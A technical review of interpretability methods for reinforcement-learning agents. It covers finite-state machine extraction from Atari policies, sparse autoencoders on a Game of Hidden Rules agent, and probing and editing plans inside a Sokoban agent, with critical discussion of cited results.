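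To fix this, they started from the full machine and simplified only its diagram. They replaced each unbranched run of states with a single arrow, unrolled loops that the agent went around only once, and combined parallel arrows between the same two states. They also collapsed the parts at the start and end of an episode where actions have no effect. This left the decision points, the states where the next state depends on the observation. For Pong, this reduced a machine of 384 states to a diagram with one decision point, which the agent reached once per round.

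To find out what the agent responds to at a decision point, Danesh and colleagues compared two frames, o₁ and o₂, that lead to different branches. For a unit u of the observation code that differs between them, a gradient-based method gives each pixel i a share Sᵢ of the difference:

Σ Sᵢ(o₁, o₂) = u(o₁) − u(o₂)

Here u is the unit's value before rounding. In Pong, the ball and the tips of the paddles had the largest shares. These are sensible things for a player to track, but the two frames were almost identical. The ball starts in a very slightly different place in odd and even rounds, and the agent had learned a separate routine for each.

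The last tool, functional pruning, tests whether such a choice matters. It deletes the branches at a decision point one by one, starting with the least used, and sends the machine down the most common branch instead. If the score doesn't fall beyond a set threshold, the deletion becomes permanent. The table shows the results for the larger of the two code sizes tested.

| Game | States before pruning | Decision points before | Decision points after | Score before | Score after |
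|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 630 | 5 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Boxing | 1,097 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Breakout | 1,659 | 5 | 0 | 404 | 404 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 895 | 34 | 0 | 3,060 | 3,080 |
| Pong | 384 | 2 | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| Seaquest | 2,244 | 18 | 0 | 2,580 | 2,580 |
| Space Invaders | 1,914 | 35 | 0 | 1,820 | 1,820 |

Each machine has no decision points left, so it plays a fixed sequence of actions whatever the screen shows. None of the machines lost a point. Agents trained with another algorithm, R2D2, gave the same result in all seven games.

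### Does the Pong agent watch the ball?

According to the first study, the Pong agent responds only to the current frame and needs no memory, yet the pruned machine follows a memorised sequence without using frames at all. Both descriptions fit the recordings because the games were deterministic. The same actions always produced the same frames, so either the frame or the position in the sequence was enough to identify the moment. No analysis of those recordings can therefore distinguish between the two descriptions.

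Minimisation can turn a fixed sequence of several hundred steps into a few rules that map frames to actions. With the smaller code size, the full Pong machine of Danesh and colleagues had 383 states and no decision points, while the minimised version had three states, all of them decision points. This is probably because most combinations of state and observation never occurred in the recorded games, which left their cells in the table empty. The minimisation algorithm was designed for incomplete tables and can fill the empty cells in whatever way gives the smallest machine.

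Results from Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing task whose episodes vary at random, support this explanation. Minimising one machine from 1,389 states to 19 cut its score from 204.9 to 147. If the smaller machine had been equivalent in every situation, it should have scored about the same.

Functional pruning shows only that the agent could have won this exact game without looking, not that it doesn't look. The original Pong agent did respond to the ball's starting position, even though it gained nothing by doing so. Starting the ball somewhere new would be more informative, because the pruned machine would probably miss it and the original agent might not.

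The approach worked best on small control tasks with random starting positions. In CartPole, where the agent keeps a pole upright on a moving cart, the pruned machine had two decision points and a perfect score of 500. It pushes the cart left until the pole's velocity becomes positive, then pushes right, which is a sensible way to slow the pole. In Lunar Lander, pruning removed only 19 of 249 decision points, so observations clearly matter there, but nobody could describe the machine concisely.

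In randomised versions of the Atari games, different episodes passed through mostly separate sets of states. Danesh and colleagues suggested that their codes may have been too crude to capture what the episodes had in common, or that the agents may have stored many action sequences and followed whichever was closest to the current situation.

### What came after

Before this re-analysis, Lu and Liu (2019), in *A²*, had applied the method to an agent that holds an underwater platform in place against forces stronger than its thrusters. The pattern of these forces changed between episodes, and the minimised machine was still too large to interpret, so they kept only the states that occurred under many different patterns. In about 70% of test episodes, the agent cycled between some of these states, each of which corresponded to thrust at its limit. They also trained the memory autoencoder with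 a recursive loss, which gave a more stable agent than the original method. Keeping only common states makes the diagram readable, but it would remove rare states like the one that stopped the Breakout agent.

Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020) wanted guarantees more than explanations. In *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, they inserted a quantized bottleneck into recurrent policy networks and combined the extracted machine with a model of the environment. A model checker, a program that verifies such systems mathematically, could then calculate whether the machine reaches its goal with a required probability. If it didn't, they either added units to the bottleneck or retrained the network, depending on how random the machine's actions were at critical points. *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (2024) uses largely the same kind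 of bottleneck.

The usual objection is that these methods are restricted to small networks, because discretising the memory scales exponentially with the number of units (*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The exponential bound can be far too pessimistic, since the Pong agent visited only a few hundred of its 3⁶⁴ codes. But that game was deterministic, and the results from randomised Atari games suggest that the number of visited states grows quickly once episodes differ.

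Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem by fixing the number of memory states in advance. They train a separate network, whose memory can only be in one of those states at a time, to imitate the agent's actions. In a drone task with 520,000 environment states, the agent reached its goal with an estimated probability of 0.61, and a controller with three memory states reached it with a verified probability of 0.58. These controllers choose each action from both the memory state and the current observation, which requires fewer states, so the count of three isn't comparable with the counts for the earlier machines.

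The verified probability applies to the controller, not to the agent it imitates. Because the method uses only the agent's observations and actions, it gives up the main advantage of insertion, and the controller's memory need not resemble the agent's. On harder problems, where one policy had to work in many different environments, the controllers fell further behind the agent. On one of these problems, the gap widened as the agent improved. A version of the imitator with continuous memory kept up with the agent, so the restriction to a few discrete states was the cause. The earlier studies lacked this comparison, which distinguishes an agent that is hard to imitate from one whose memory doesn't fit into a small machine.

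*Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) also extracts separate machines, from networks whose inputs can take infinitely many values. *Opening the AI black box* (2024) turns the hidden states of recurrent networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks into bits or whole numbers, then converts the networks into Python programs. *Codebook Features* (2023) applies the idea of inserting discrete codes to other networks, including language models, by replacing the activations in every hidden layer with entries from a learned list.

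Koul and colleagues inserted the discrete codes after training because networks they had trained from scratch with discrete memory did not play Atari well. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) trains a policy by imitation with a discrete code as its only memory from the start. A finite-state machine extracted from such a policy would describe the memory the policy itself uses, rather than that of a fine-tuned copy, but it would not help explain an agent already trained with continuous memory.

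## A sparse autoencoder that also predicts the action

Koul and colleagues obtained discrete codes whose meaning nobody had worked out. In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) chose a task simple enough that they knew in advance which concepts were needed to solve it. They trained an agent on the task, trained an auxiliary network to split the agent's activations into separate features, and checked the features against those concepts.

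### Two rules and one guess

The task comes from the Game of Hidden Rules (GOHR), which *The Game of Hidden Rules* (2022) proposed as a test of how machine learning systems discover rules. The board is a 6 by 6 grid with a bucket at each corner. In this version, it starts with nine pieces of various shapes and colours. The player puts one piece at a time into a bucket. If the move obeys the hidden rule, the piece leaves the board; otherwise it returns to its square. The player aims to clear the board with as few rejected moves as possible.

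Tan and colleagues used two rules, both of which depend only on shape:

| Shape | Bucket under rule R1 | Bucket under rule R2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

Each episode uses one of the two rules. The agent isn't told which one and can't tell from the board, so its first move has to be a guess. Because the rules disagree about every shape, one well-chosen guess is enough to identify the rule. If the game accepts a circle in bucket 0, the rule is R1, and if it rejects the move, the rule is R2. Trying a circle in bucket 2 wouldn't help, since both rules forbid it.

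If the two rules are equally likely, an ideal player makes one mistake in half of the episodes and none in the other half. It therefore averages 0.5 mistakes per nine pieces, an error rate of 0.5/9 ≈ 0.056. Tan and colleagues give this figure as the ideal but don't report the agent's actual rate.

### The agent and its three decision tokens

The agent is a six-layer transformer with 256 activations per token. Its input is a sequence of tokens covering up to eight past rounds and the current board. The tokens give the coordinates, shape, colour and size of each piece, and the chosen coordinates, bucket and game's response for each past move.

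This history includes rejected moves. *Toward a Metrology for Artificial Intelligence* (Mathew, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave an earlier GOHR agent only its recent successful moves, so after a rejected first move, that agent's boards and past moves would have been the same as before the move.

The network first learned to imitate successful moves from episodes generated by a script. By the end of this stage, it chose an occupied square 99.97% of the time but matched the script's choice of bucket only 57.6% of the time. It then trained by reinforcement learning for 10,000 episodes. *AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules* (Mathew, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the game's usual reward as 0 for an accepted move and −1 for a rejected one. After this training, Tan and colleagues froze the weights, so any change of strategy within an episode had to come from the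 history in the input.

The agent chooses a move in three steps, first the column x, then the row y, then the bucket k:

P(x, y, k) = P(x) · P(y | x) · P(k | x, y)

A special marker token precedes each choice. The network computes its logits, the scores that softmax turns into probabilities, from the activations at that marker. Tan and colleagues saved the activations at all three markers. At the last marker, the network has already selected the piece and only has to choose the bucket.

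### The loss, term by term

A layer with 256 units may represent far more than 256 properties, if each property has its own direction and only a few are present at once. This idea is called the superposition hypothesis. If it is right, single units are hard to read because each one mixes many properties. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to separate them. In its standard form, it computes

z = ReLU(Wh + b)  and  ĥ = Σ zⱼdⱼ + b′

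where h is the list of activations and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The code z has more entries than h. Each entry zⱼ has its own direction dⱼ in the space of activations, and the entry and its direction together make up a feature. The feature is active when zⱼ is above zero. An entry can take any value from zero upwards, unlike the three-valued entries of Koul and colleagues' codes.

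Tan and colleagues trained their autoencoder to minimise

L = ‖ĥ − h‖² + β‖z‖₁ + α‖G(z) − ℓ‖²

The first term is the error in reconstructing the activations. Minimizing it alone would not produce readable features, because a code with more entries than h can copy h in another jumbled form.

The second term adds up the entries of the code, so every active feature increases the loss. A larger β leaves fewer features active and makes the reconstruction worse. The penalty is meant to make the autoencoder rebuild the activations using one feature for each property.

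These two terms make up the usual loss. The third term, which had a weight α of 0.1, is unusual. It trains G, a linear head (a single layer of weights), to predict the agent's list of logits ℓ from the code.

The action head is needed because the first two terms don't depend on how the agent uses its activations. In the door-and-lamp example, the lamp unit varies as much as the door unit, so representing the lamp lowers an ordinary sparse autoencoder's loss as much as representing the door does. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, warn that these autoencoders may learn more about the structure of the data than about the network's computation. With the action head, representing the door lowers the loss further because it helps predict the action.

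It is hard to tell from α = 0.1 how strong this pressure was, because that depends on how large the logits are compared with the activations. Even weak pressure may be enough to make the code represent actions. In simulations with a different kind of network, *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (2025) found that a linear action head made a compressed code represent actions instead of noise, even when only 1% of the data had action labels.

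Braun and colleagues addressed the same worry more directly. They put the rebuilt activations ĥ back into the frozen network and trained the autoencoder to preserve the network's output. In the language model GPT-2 small, an ordinary sparse autoencoder needed an average of 69.4 active features per token, while theirs needed 27.5 for about the same loss of performance. Many of the ordinary autoencoder's features were apparently of little use to the network. In their design, the network's own later layers compute the output from the rebuilt activations, whereas Tan and colleagues' head consists of new weights. That head could therefore predict the action partly from features that the agent ignores, just as one can guess from the lamp that the agent will go forward.

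### Precision and recall

To find out what the features represent, Tan and colleagues labelled each decision with the shape of the chosen piece and the chosen bucket. For a concept c, such as "the agent chose a circle", the precision of feature j is the share of its active decisions in which the concept is true:

Prec(j, c) = P(c = 1 | zⱼ > 0)

All features with a precision of at least τ form the concept's group. Recall is the share of the concept's decisions in which at least one member of the group is active:

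Recall(c, τ) = P(at least one feature in the group is active | c = 1)

Group precision runs the other way. It is the share of decisions with at least one active member in which the concept is true. The results come from 10,000 held-out samples:

| Concepts | Recall at τ = 0.8 | Group precision at τ = 0.8 | Average recall for τ from 0.30 to 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four shapes | 0.785 | 0.722 | 0.824 |
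| Four buckets | 1.000 | 0.513 | 1.000 |

Group precision can be lower than 80% because the members' false positives add up. Suppose four features are all active in the same 80 correct decisions, and each is also active in 20 wrong decisions where the other three are inactive. Each feature has a precision of 80%, but the group's is 80/(80 + 80), or 50%. The bucket groups' precision is also about 50%.

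This makes the perfect recall less impressive, since a group that was always active would also have a recall of 1. Tan and colleagues don't say how often the agent chose each bucket. If it chose all four equally often, a typical bucket group was active in 0.25/0.513 ≈ 49% of all decisions, and in almost a third of those where the agent chose a different bucket. By the same calculation, a typical shape group was active in only about 10% of decisions about other shapes, so the shape groups may well be the better detectors despite their lower recall.

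Some matches may also be due to chance. The paper shows a feature numbered 8720, so the code seems to have at least 34 entries for every activation. A feature that is active only once in the sample has a precision of either 0 or 1 for every concept, and enough such features could raise recall by luck. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) guarded against this in a similar test by selecting features on 1,000 games and scoring them on another 1,000. Tan and colleagues don't describe such a split.

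Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, show that a large code can score well without learning good features. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models but kept parts of the autoencoders at or near their random starting values. These restricted autoencoders reached an accuracy of 0.69 at detecting concepts such as sentiment from the single best feature, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones.

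### From a rejected guess to the other rule

In one episode under R1, the agent first moved a triangle to bucket 2, which would have been correct under R2. The game rejected the move. The agent then moved a triangle to bucket 3, as R1 requires, and its third move was also correct. The active feature groups matched these choices, with "triangle" and "bucket 2" active at the first decision and "triangle" and "bucket 3" at the second. In an episode under R2, the same opening strategy succeeded immediately.

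The rejection is the most likely cause of the switch, because it was the only new information in the input. But if the agent samples its actions, a single switch could also be chance. The error rate over many episodes would distinguish these explanations.

Some individual features represent a shape and a bucket together. One is most active when the agent starts an episode by sending a circle to bucket 1, a move that succeeds about half the time. Tan and colleagues associate this feature with the agent trying out one rule before it knows which applies. Feature 8720 is most active when the agent correctly sends a square to bucket 2, as R1 requires.

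Feature 8720 may represent the agent's knowledge that R1 is in force, but a simpler explanation is that it represents only the move "square to bucket 2". The agent seems to try R2 first, so it has little reason to send a square to bucket 2 until a rejection has ruled R2 out. Those moves would therefore nearly always be correct either way. The circle feature is more interesting because it seems to respond less to the same move later in an episode. Its stronger response early on could reflect the agent's uncertainty about the rule, or just the lack of any past moves in the input.

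### Concepts that restate the action

The chosen bucket is part of the action. The agent computes its bucket logits from the activations at the last marker, so those activations must contain the information that determines the logits. The third term of the loss trains the code to keep that information, so finding the bucket in the code is almost guaranteed. An agent that ignored the rule and sorted pieces by colour could get the same bucket score.

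The chosen shape is a somewhat better test. The agent outputs coordinates rather than a shape, so the network has to look up which piece is on that square, which connects the code to the board. But the label still describes what the agent chose. Once the agent knows the rule, the bucket also reveals the shape, since under R1 only circles go into bucket 0. A feature for "circle to bucket 1" can have high precision for both concepts and count towards both scores.

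Tan and colleagues present the task as a test of whether the agent separates relevant properties from other visible ones, but they scored only shapes and buckets. Colour would have been a useful comparison, because the chosen piece's colour is as visible as its shape but irrelevant to the rule. If the code had represented shape well and colour badly, that would have been evidence that the agent separates relevant properties from irrelevant ones.

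The paper also doesn't report separate scores for the three markers. Finding the bucket at the first marker would be more impressive, because the agent doesn't choose the bucket until two steps later.

Sparse autoencoders don't inherently have this problem. Karvonen and colleagues applied them to language models that had learned chess and Othello only from lists of moves. They tested whether the features captured the positions of the pieces, which the models don't output. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, the features scored 0.85 for chess and 0.95 for Othello, compared with 0.01 and 0.08 for features from randomly initialised models. Linear probes scored 0.98 and 0.99, so the autoencoders had missed some of the information in the activations.

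The features found also depend on the choice of layer. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found features for the state of the board in the middle layers of an Othello model. A later layer had many features for legal moves, and these directly raised the scores of those moves. Someone who studied only that layer would mostly rediscover the model's output.

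In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models*, DuPlessie trained an autoencoder without an action head on a Ms. Pac-Man agent. One feature became active when the player was losing its last life. The game ignores the agent's actions at that point, so it is not obvious why training produced the feature. The feature also pushed the agent towards moving up and right, because the autoencoder read the final layer, where every active feature changes the action scores by a fixed pattern. Of these two descriptions of the feature, only the first describes what is happening in the game.

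### Testing for the rule itself

Tan and colleagues report no score for which rule is in force, the fact about the environment that matters most in this study. They also don't report how accurately the head predicts the logits, compare their results with a run without the head, or change the code to see whether the agent's moves change. They acknowledge that the two rules are closely related, that the evidence from episodes is qualitative, and that combining features into groups can hide redundancy. They restrict their strongest conclusion to this two-rule task.

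The easiest improvement would be to retrain the autoencoder with α = 0 and score both versions on the hidden rule. *SkyNet* (2026) similarly compares card-game agents trained with and without extra prediction heads by probing their activations for information about cards the player can't see. Probes on only one of the three sets of activations, from an agent with the extra heads, predicted both of the hidden-card properties tested better than guessing the average value would.

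In GOHR, nobody can know the rule before the game's first response, so accuracy should be 50% until then, and a higher score would mean there is a mistake in the experiment. After that, accuracy should rise towards 100% if the activations contain the rule. The first marker is the best place to measure accuracy, because the agent hasn't yet chosen the bucket that would reveal the rule. The experiment would also need a probe on the raw input for comparison, since the history already contains the answer.

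That would still leave open whether the agent uses the information. To find out, researchers could edit the autoencoder's code and pass the rebuilt activations back to the agent, as studies of robot policies have done. One edit would change the rule from R1 to R2 and leave the shape alone. Circles should then go to bucket 1 instead of 0, stars to 3 instead of 1, squares to 0 instead of 2, and triangles to 2 instead of 3. This would be a better test than strengthening "bucket 3" and seeing more pieces go into bucket 3, which would prove little.

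No fixed change to the four bucket scores can do all of this, because it would have to raise bucket 1 more than bucket 0, bucket 0 more than bucket 2, bucket 2 more than bucket 3, and bucket 3 more than bucket 1. Changing a feature by a fixed amount in the final layer essentially changes the scores by fixed amounts, so the edit has to come earlier, before the network has combined the shape with the rule.

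Researchers could look for features that distinguish R1 from R2 in decisions about circles, then change the same features in decisions about stars, squares and triangles. They would need a control with random directions, because Korznikov and colleagues found that codes with random directions still scored 0.57 to 0.62 on an editing test, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for fully trained ones. If only the circles changed buckets, the features would represent particular moves. If the other shapes also went to their R2 buckets, far more often than with the random directions, the agent would be using a representation of the rule.

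## Finding and editing plans in a Sokoban agent

Researchers have edited plans in this way inside agents that play Sokoban. Each level had four boxes and four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable.

The agents used Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), one of the designs Chung and colleagues had studied. A DRC agent has no model of the game, but it solves more levels if researchers make it stand still for a few steps first, as if it used those steps to plan.

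In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues tested whether a Sokoban agent plans. They define a planning agent as one that forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

### A memory laid out like the board

Each of the agent's three memory layers holds 32 numbers for every square of the 8 by 8 board. Each layer therefore has 32 channels, and each channel is a map of the board with one value per square. To update a square, a layer combines the numbers at that square and its neighbours, using the same weights everywhere. The agent runs through the three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. After the last tick, further layers turn the memory into action probabilities.

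This layout makes the agent unusually easy to probe. Information about a square is likely to be in the 32 numbers that belong to that square, whereas in most networks it could be anywhere in a layer.

### Two concepts for every square

Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent might plan with two concepts:

- The agent approach direction is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square.
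- The box push direction is the direction in which a box will next leave the square.

Each concept has five values: up, down, left, right and never. The labels describe what the agent does later, so the researchers could fill them in only after the episode ended.

The smallest probes read the 32 numbers at one square and score each of the five values, which takes 32 × 5 = 160 weights. Larger probes also read the eight surrounding squares and have 1,440 weights. The researchers trained both kinds on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes from other levels.

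Accuracy would be a poor measure here because most squares have the label "never". If boxes will leave only 10 of the 64 squares, a probe that always answers "never" is right 84% of the time. The researchers therefore used the macro F1 score. For one value of the concept, with precision P and recall R,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

and the macro F1 is the average over the five values. The probe that always answers "never" gets about 0.92 for that value and 0 for the four directions, so its macro F1 is only 0.18.

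Probes on the agent's memory scored far higher than probes on the raw observation, in all three layers and for both concepts. Adding the surrounding squares helped the raw-observation probes a lot but the memory probes very little, so the agent apparently stores its plan for each square at that square's position in its memory.

The raw-observation baseline is fairly weak, because a linear probe given only one square of empty floor can't predict whether a box will cross it. The comparison therefore shows only that the agent's layers have brought information about the rest of the board to that square.

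### Watching a plan form

Decoding every square at once gives a map of arrows, which usually join into paths from boxes to targets. The map has some mistakes, which disappear in later steps. Bush and colleagues decoded the memory after every tick and saw the paths grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, often in several places at once.

Some paths also changed. In one level, the first map showed a box going down a short corridor, where it would have cut the agent off from another box and its target. The arrows soon switched to a longer route that kept the corridor open. In other levels, two paths led to the same target until one switched to a free target.

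The researchers also altered levels during play. When they built a wall across a planned route, the arrows changed to go around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the arrows changed to follow it in some levels but not in others. Paths formed even when the researchers removed the agent from the board. These selected examples from handmade levels show what the agent can do, but not how often it does it.

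Two experiments measured this process. In the first, the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and the decoded plans predicted its later actions steadily better. In the second, a box stood next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target lay at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocked the corridor and made the level unsolvable. The agent solved at least half of the levels without extra time when the corridor had length 2, but needed three extra steps to do so when it had length 14. This would be expected if a plan spreads gradually back from the far end.

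### Steering the agent onto a longer route

None of this shows that the agent follows the decoded plan. To test that, Bush and colleagues edited the memory at chosen squares. If g is the list of 32 numbers at a square and w the probe's weights for a value such as "left", the edited memory is

g′ = g + w

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and 200 in which it could push one box along a short or a long route. Without edits, the agent took the short option. At every step, they added the weights for "never" to the squares of the short route. They also added the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route until the agent set off along it. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level the long way.

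For comparison, they repeated the edits with random vectors of similar size. The table gives the success rates.

| Edited layer | Long walk, probe | Long walk, random | Long push, probe | Long push, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well in some cases, though their success rates for the long walk varied widely between the five sets of vectors, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 points. One possible reason for their success is that almost any disturbance along the short path can put the agent off it, which may be enough in a level with only two options. When the researchers edited only the long route, success rates fell, particularly for walking.

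In a further experiment, the researchers made 200 corridor levels that the agent never solved without extra thinking time. They then edited the agent's activations for either the entrance square, so that it would "plan" to step into the corridor, or the first box, so that it would "plan" to push it aside. With suitable edits, the agent solved levels it otherwise always failed. This is harder to explain as a disturbance, because random damage would seldom help the agent solve a level. The experiment again used random vectors as a baseline.

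In layer 2, the edit to the agent's path worked very well, while the edit to the box's direction did no better than random vectors. In layer 3, the box edit worked much better than the path edit. The layers may therefore have different functions, even though probes could decode both concepts about equally well from all three.

### A smaller edit for harder levels

Handmade levels with two clear options are an easy setting for such a test. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC agent for about two billion steps and tested it on standard hard levels. Their direction probes took 192 numbers per square as input, drawn from all three layers and both parts of each layer's memory. They used nearly the same two concepts, but defined the agent's direction as the one in which it would leave a square.

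They also changed the edit. Adding w shifts the memory by the same amount whatever it already contains. Taufeeque and colleagues instead looked for the smallest change that raises the probe's score to a chosen level α. With h for the activations at a square and p for the probe's weights, the edit is

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − p·h) / ‖p‖²

The current score is p·h. A change at right angles to p doesn't affect the score, so the shortest way to raise it is to move along p. Adding tp to h raises the score by t‖p‖², and setting the new score equal to α gives the fraction in the formula. If the score is already above α, the maximum is 0 and the activations don't change.

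Take p = (3, 4), h = (1, 0) and α = 13. The score is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3, so it has to rise by 10. Since ‖p‖² = 9 + 16 = 25, the edit adds 10/25 = 0.4 times p:

h′ = (1, 0) + 0.4 × (3, 4) = (2.2, 1.6)

The new score is 3 × 2.2 + 4 × 1.6 = 13, as intended. Adding the whole of p would have given (4, 4) and a score of 28, which is far too high. For the direction probes, the researchers also set the scores of the other four values to zero. They saw an effect on the hard levels only with this more careful edit.

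### Readable but rarely decisive

Taufeeque and colleagues tested four properties in this way. The causal effect in the table is the share of edits after which the agent acted as intended, a measure of causal faithfulness. F1 here ranges from 0 to 100 and isn't comparable to the macro F1, because the researchers calculated it differently.

| Property | F1 | Causal effect, average | Causal effect, best case |
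|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent direction | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The next box to move was slightly easier to read than the agent's direction, but editing it had less effect. The box direction scored only 12 points lower in F1 than the agent's direction, but its average causal effect was nine times smaller. The edits strongly support only one of the four properties as an explanation of the agent's moves, although three would have looked promising from the F1 scores alone.

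The box edit seemed to work only if the new direction didn't create an obvious deadlock, such as a box stuck against a wall it needed to leave. For the best case, the researchers therefore tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if at least one worked without such a deadlock.

This measure is generous, because three attempts succeed more often than one. If each attempt had an independent 49.3% chance, at least one would succeed in

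1 − 0.507³ ≈ 0.87

or 87% of cases, compared with the reported 82.5%. For the agent's direction, the same calculation gives 20%, compared with 20.7%. The jump from average to best case is therefore about what extra attempts alone would produce. Deadlocks may well explain many failures, but these figures are weak evidence for it.

### Why an edit can fail although the agent uses the concept

A low causal effect has several possible explanations besides the obvious one that the agent ignores the property.

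The edit may contradict the rest of the agent's memory. Taufeeque and colleagues changed only the square where the relevant box, target or agent stood. The other squares still held the old route, so the agent received two incompatible plans. In the shortcut levels, Bush and colleagues suppressed the entire short route, so less of the memory contradicted the edit.

The agent may also correct an edited plan. In one nearly empty level, edits to the box direction steered the agent for four steps. When the edits stopped, it worked out a shorter route and took it. An agent that keeps improving its plan should discard a bad one, so an edit can stop working even if the agent uses what was edited.

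Both teams found that the success of an edit depended on choosing an intermediate strength, α. If α is too low, the old value remains, and if it is too high, the activations move outside the range that occurs in play and the agent starts to act at random.

Finally, the property may not matter at the moment of the edit. While the agent is pushing a box, the box's route already determines the next move, so a separate plan for the agent's own path is redundant. This probably explains much of the gap between the 98.8% success rate for walking edits in the shortcut levels and the 7.1% rate for edits to the agent's direction in hard levels. In the shortcut levels, the agent had to walk to the boxes before it could push any. The two studies also used different trained agents and edits, and we can't infer from either figure alone how much the agent generally relies on its planned path. Measuring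 that would require separating the steps with a push from those without.

### Walking in circles

The decoded plan helps explain why the agent sometimes walks in a circle back to its starting point without touching a box, even though each step reduces its reward by 0.1 points. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles in medium-difficulty levels, and most of the cycles began in the first five steps.

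The researchers suspected that the agent was moving in cycles to gain time to plan. On hard levels, the plan decoded at the start of a cycle had an F1 of 51.1, compared with 68.1 at matching times outside cycles. It then improved by 0.96 points per step, versus 0.60 outside cycles. These results are correlational, but the researchers also changed how much time the agent had. Making it stand still for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. When they trained new agents with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving, the agents replaced many of their cycle steps with standing still.

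This is good evidence that most of the circling serves to improve the plan, but it doesn't show that the agent represents that it is stalling. A probe for whether the agent was in a cycle reached an F1 of only 31.0, compared with 12.8 for always answering "yes".

The researchers also trained a network without memory on the same game. A probe could read this network's planned box directions about as well as the original agent's (F1 of 84.5), but the network recomputed its plan at every step and gained nothing from earlier steps. An agent therefore needs memory to improve its plan over several steps, but not to form one that a probe can read.

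### Finding the plan without a probe

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the same agent's plan without an auxiliary network. They inspected all 96 channels in the three layers. In 20 of them, a high value on a square meant a box would later leave it in a particular direction. Another 10 did the same for the agent's movement, and 29 combined several directions. They call these 59 "path channels". The other 37 mostly held the next move or the positions of objects, or had no meaning the researchers could identify.

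Some path channels covered roughly the next ten steps, and others covered steps 10 to 50. The agent can therefore plan two different pushes from the same square. A long-term channel holds the second push until the first has happened, and then a short-term channel holds it. The probes' concept has only one value per square, the next push, so it can't represent the second push.

To test the labels, the researchers erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step and let the agent recompute those channels from the current observation. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the 37 others lowered it by 10.5%. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, which lowered the share by 41.3%. The plan carried over in the path channels therefore matters for solving levels.

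They then edited the channels directly. Edits to the box channels changed the agent's action as intended in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% at best for the earlier probe, a difference within the margins of error. For the agent's own movement, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. This difference is large, but the probe results came from hard levels, while the later study generally used medium ones. Edits to the channels for the next move succeeded about 99% of the time, but these channels are so close to the output that changing them is nearly the same as changing the action.

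According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that are merely correlated with the plan. The worked example shows how this weakens an edit. Suppose the first activation is a path channel and the second, like the lamp in the door-and-lamp example, helps the probe's prediction but doesn't affect the action. Training a probe only to predict does nothing to discourage it from using the second activation. The edit raised the probe's score from 3 to 13, but it changed the first activation by only 1.2, from 1 to 2.2, while changing the second by 1.6.

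### How the weights build a route

Because single channels hold the plan, the researchers could look for the process that builds it in the weights between channels. For each pair of channels, these weights form a small table, or kernel, that determines how a value on one square affects the squares around it at the next update. The process has five parts:

1. Kernels that respond to the agent, boxes and targets start short pieces of path next to them.
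2. Plan extension kernels lengthen each piece by one square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. The kernels for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a path tends to turn only when something blocks it.
3. Walls and targets contribute negative values, which stop a path from running through them.
4. The extension kernels also spread negative values back along a path that has hit a wall. This erases the dead end and lets another route develop.
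5. When short-term channels hold different directions for the same square, each suppresses the others until the strongest one remains.

In a corridor with squares numbered 1 to 7, for example, a box on square 2 must move right from squares 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 to reach a target on square 7. The first kernels mark square 2, where the box is, and square 6, next to the target. One extension adds squares 3 and 5, and a second adds square 4, which completes the route. Extending only from the box would take four steps. This explains the growth from both ends that Bush and colleagues had seen in their maps of arrows.

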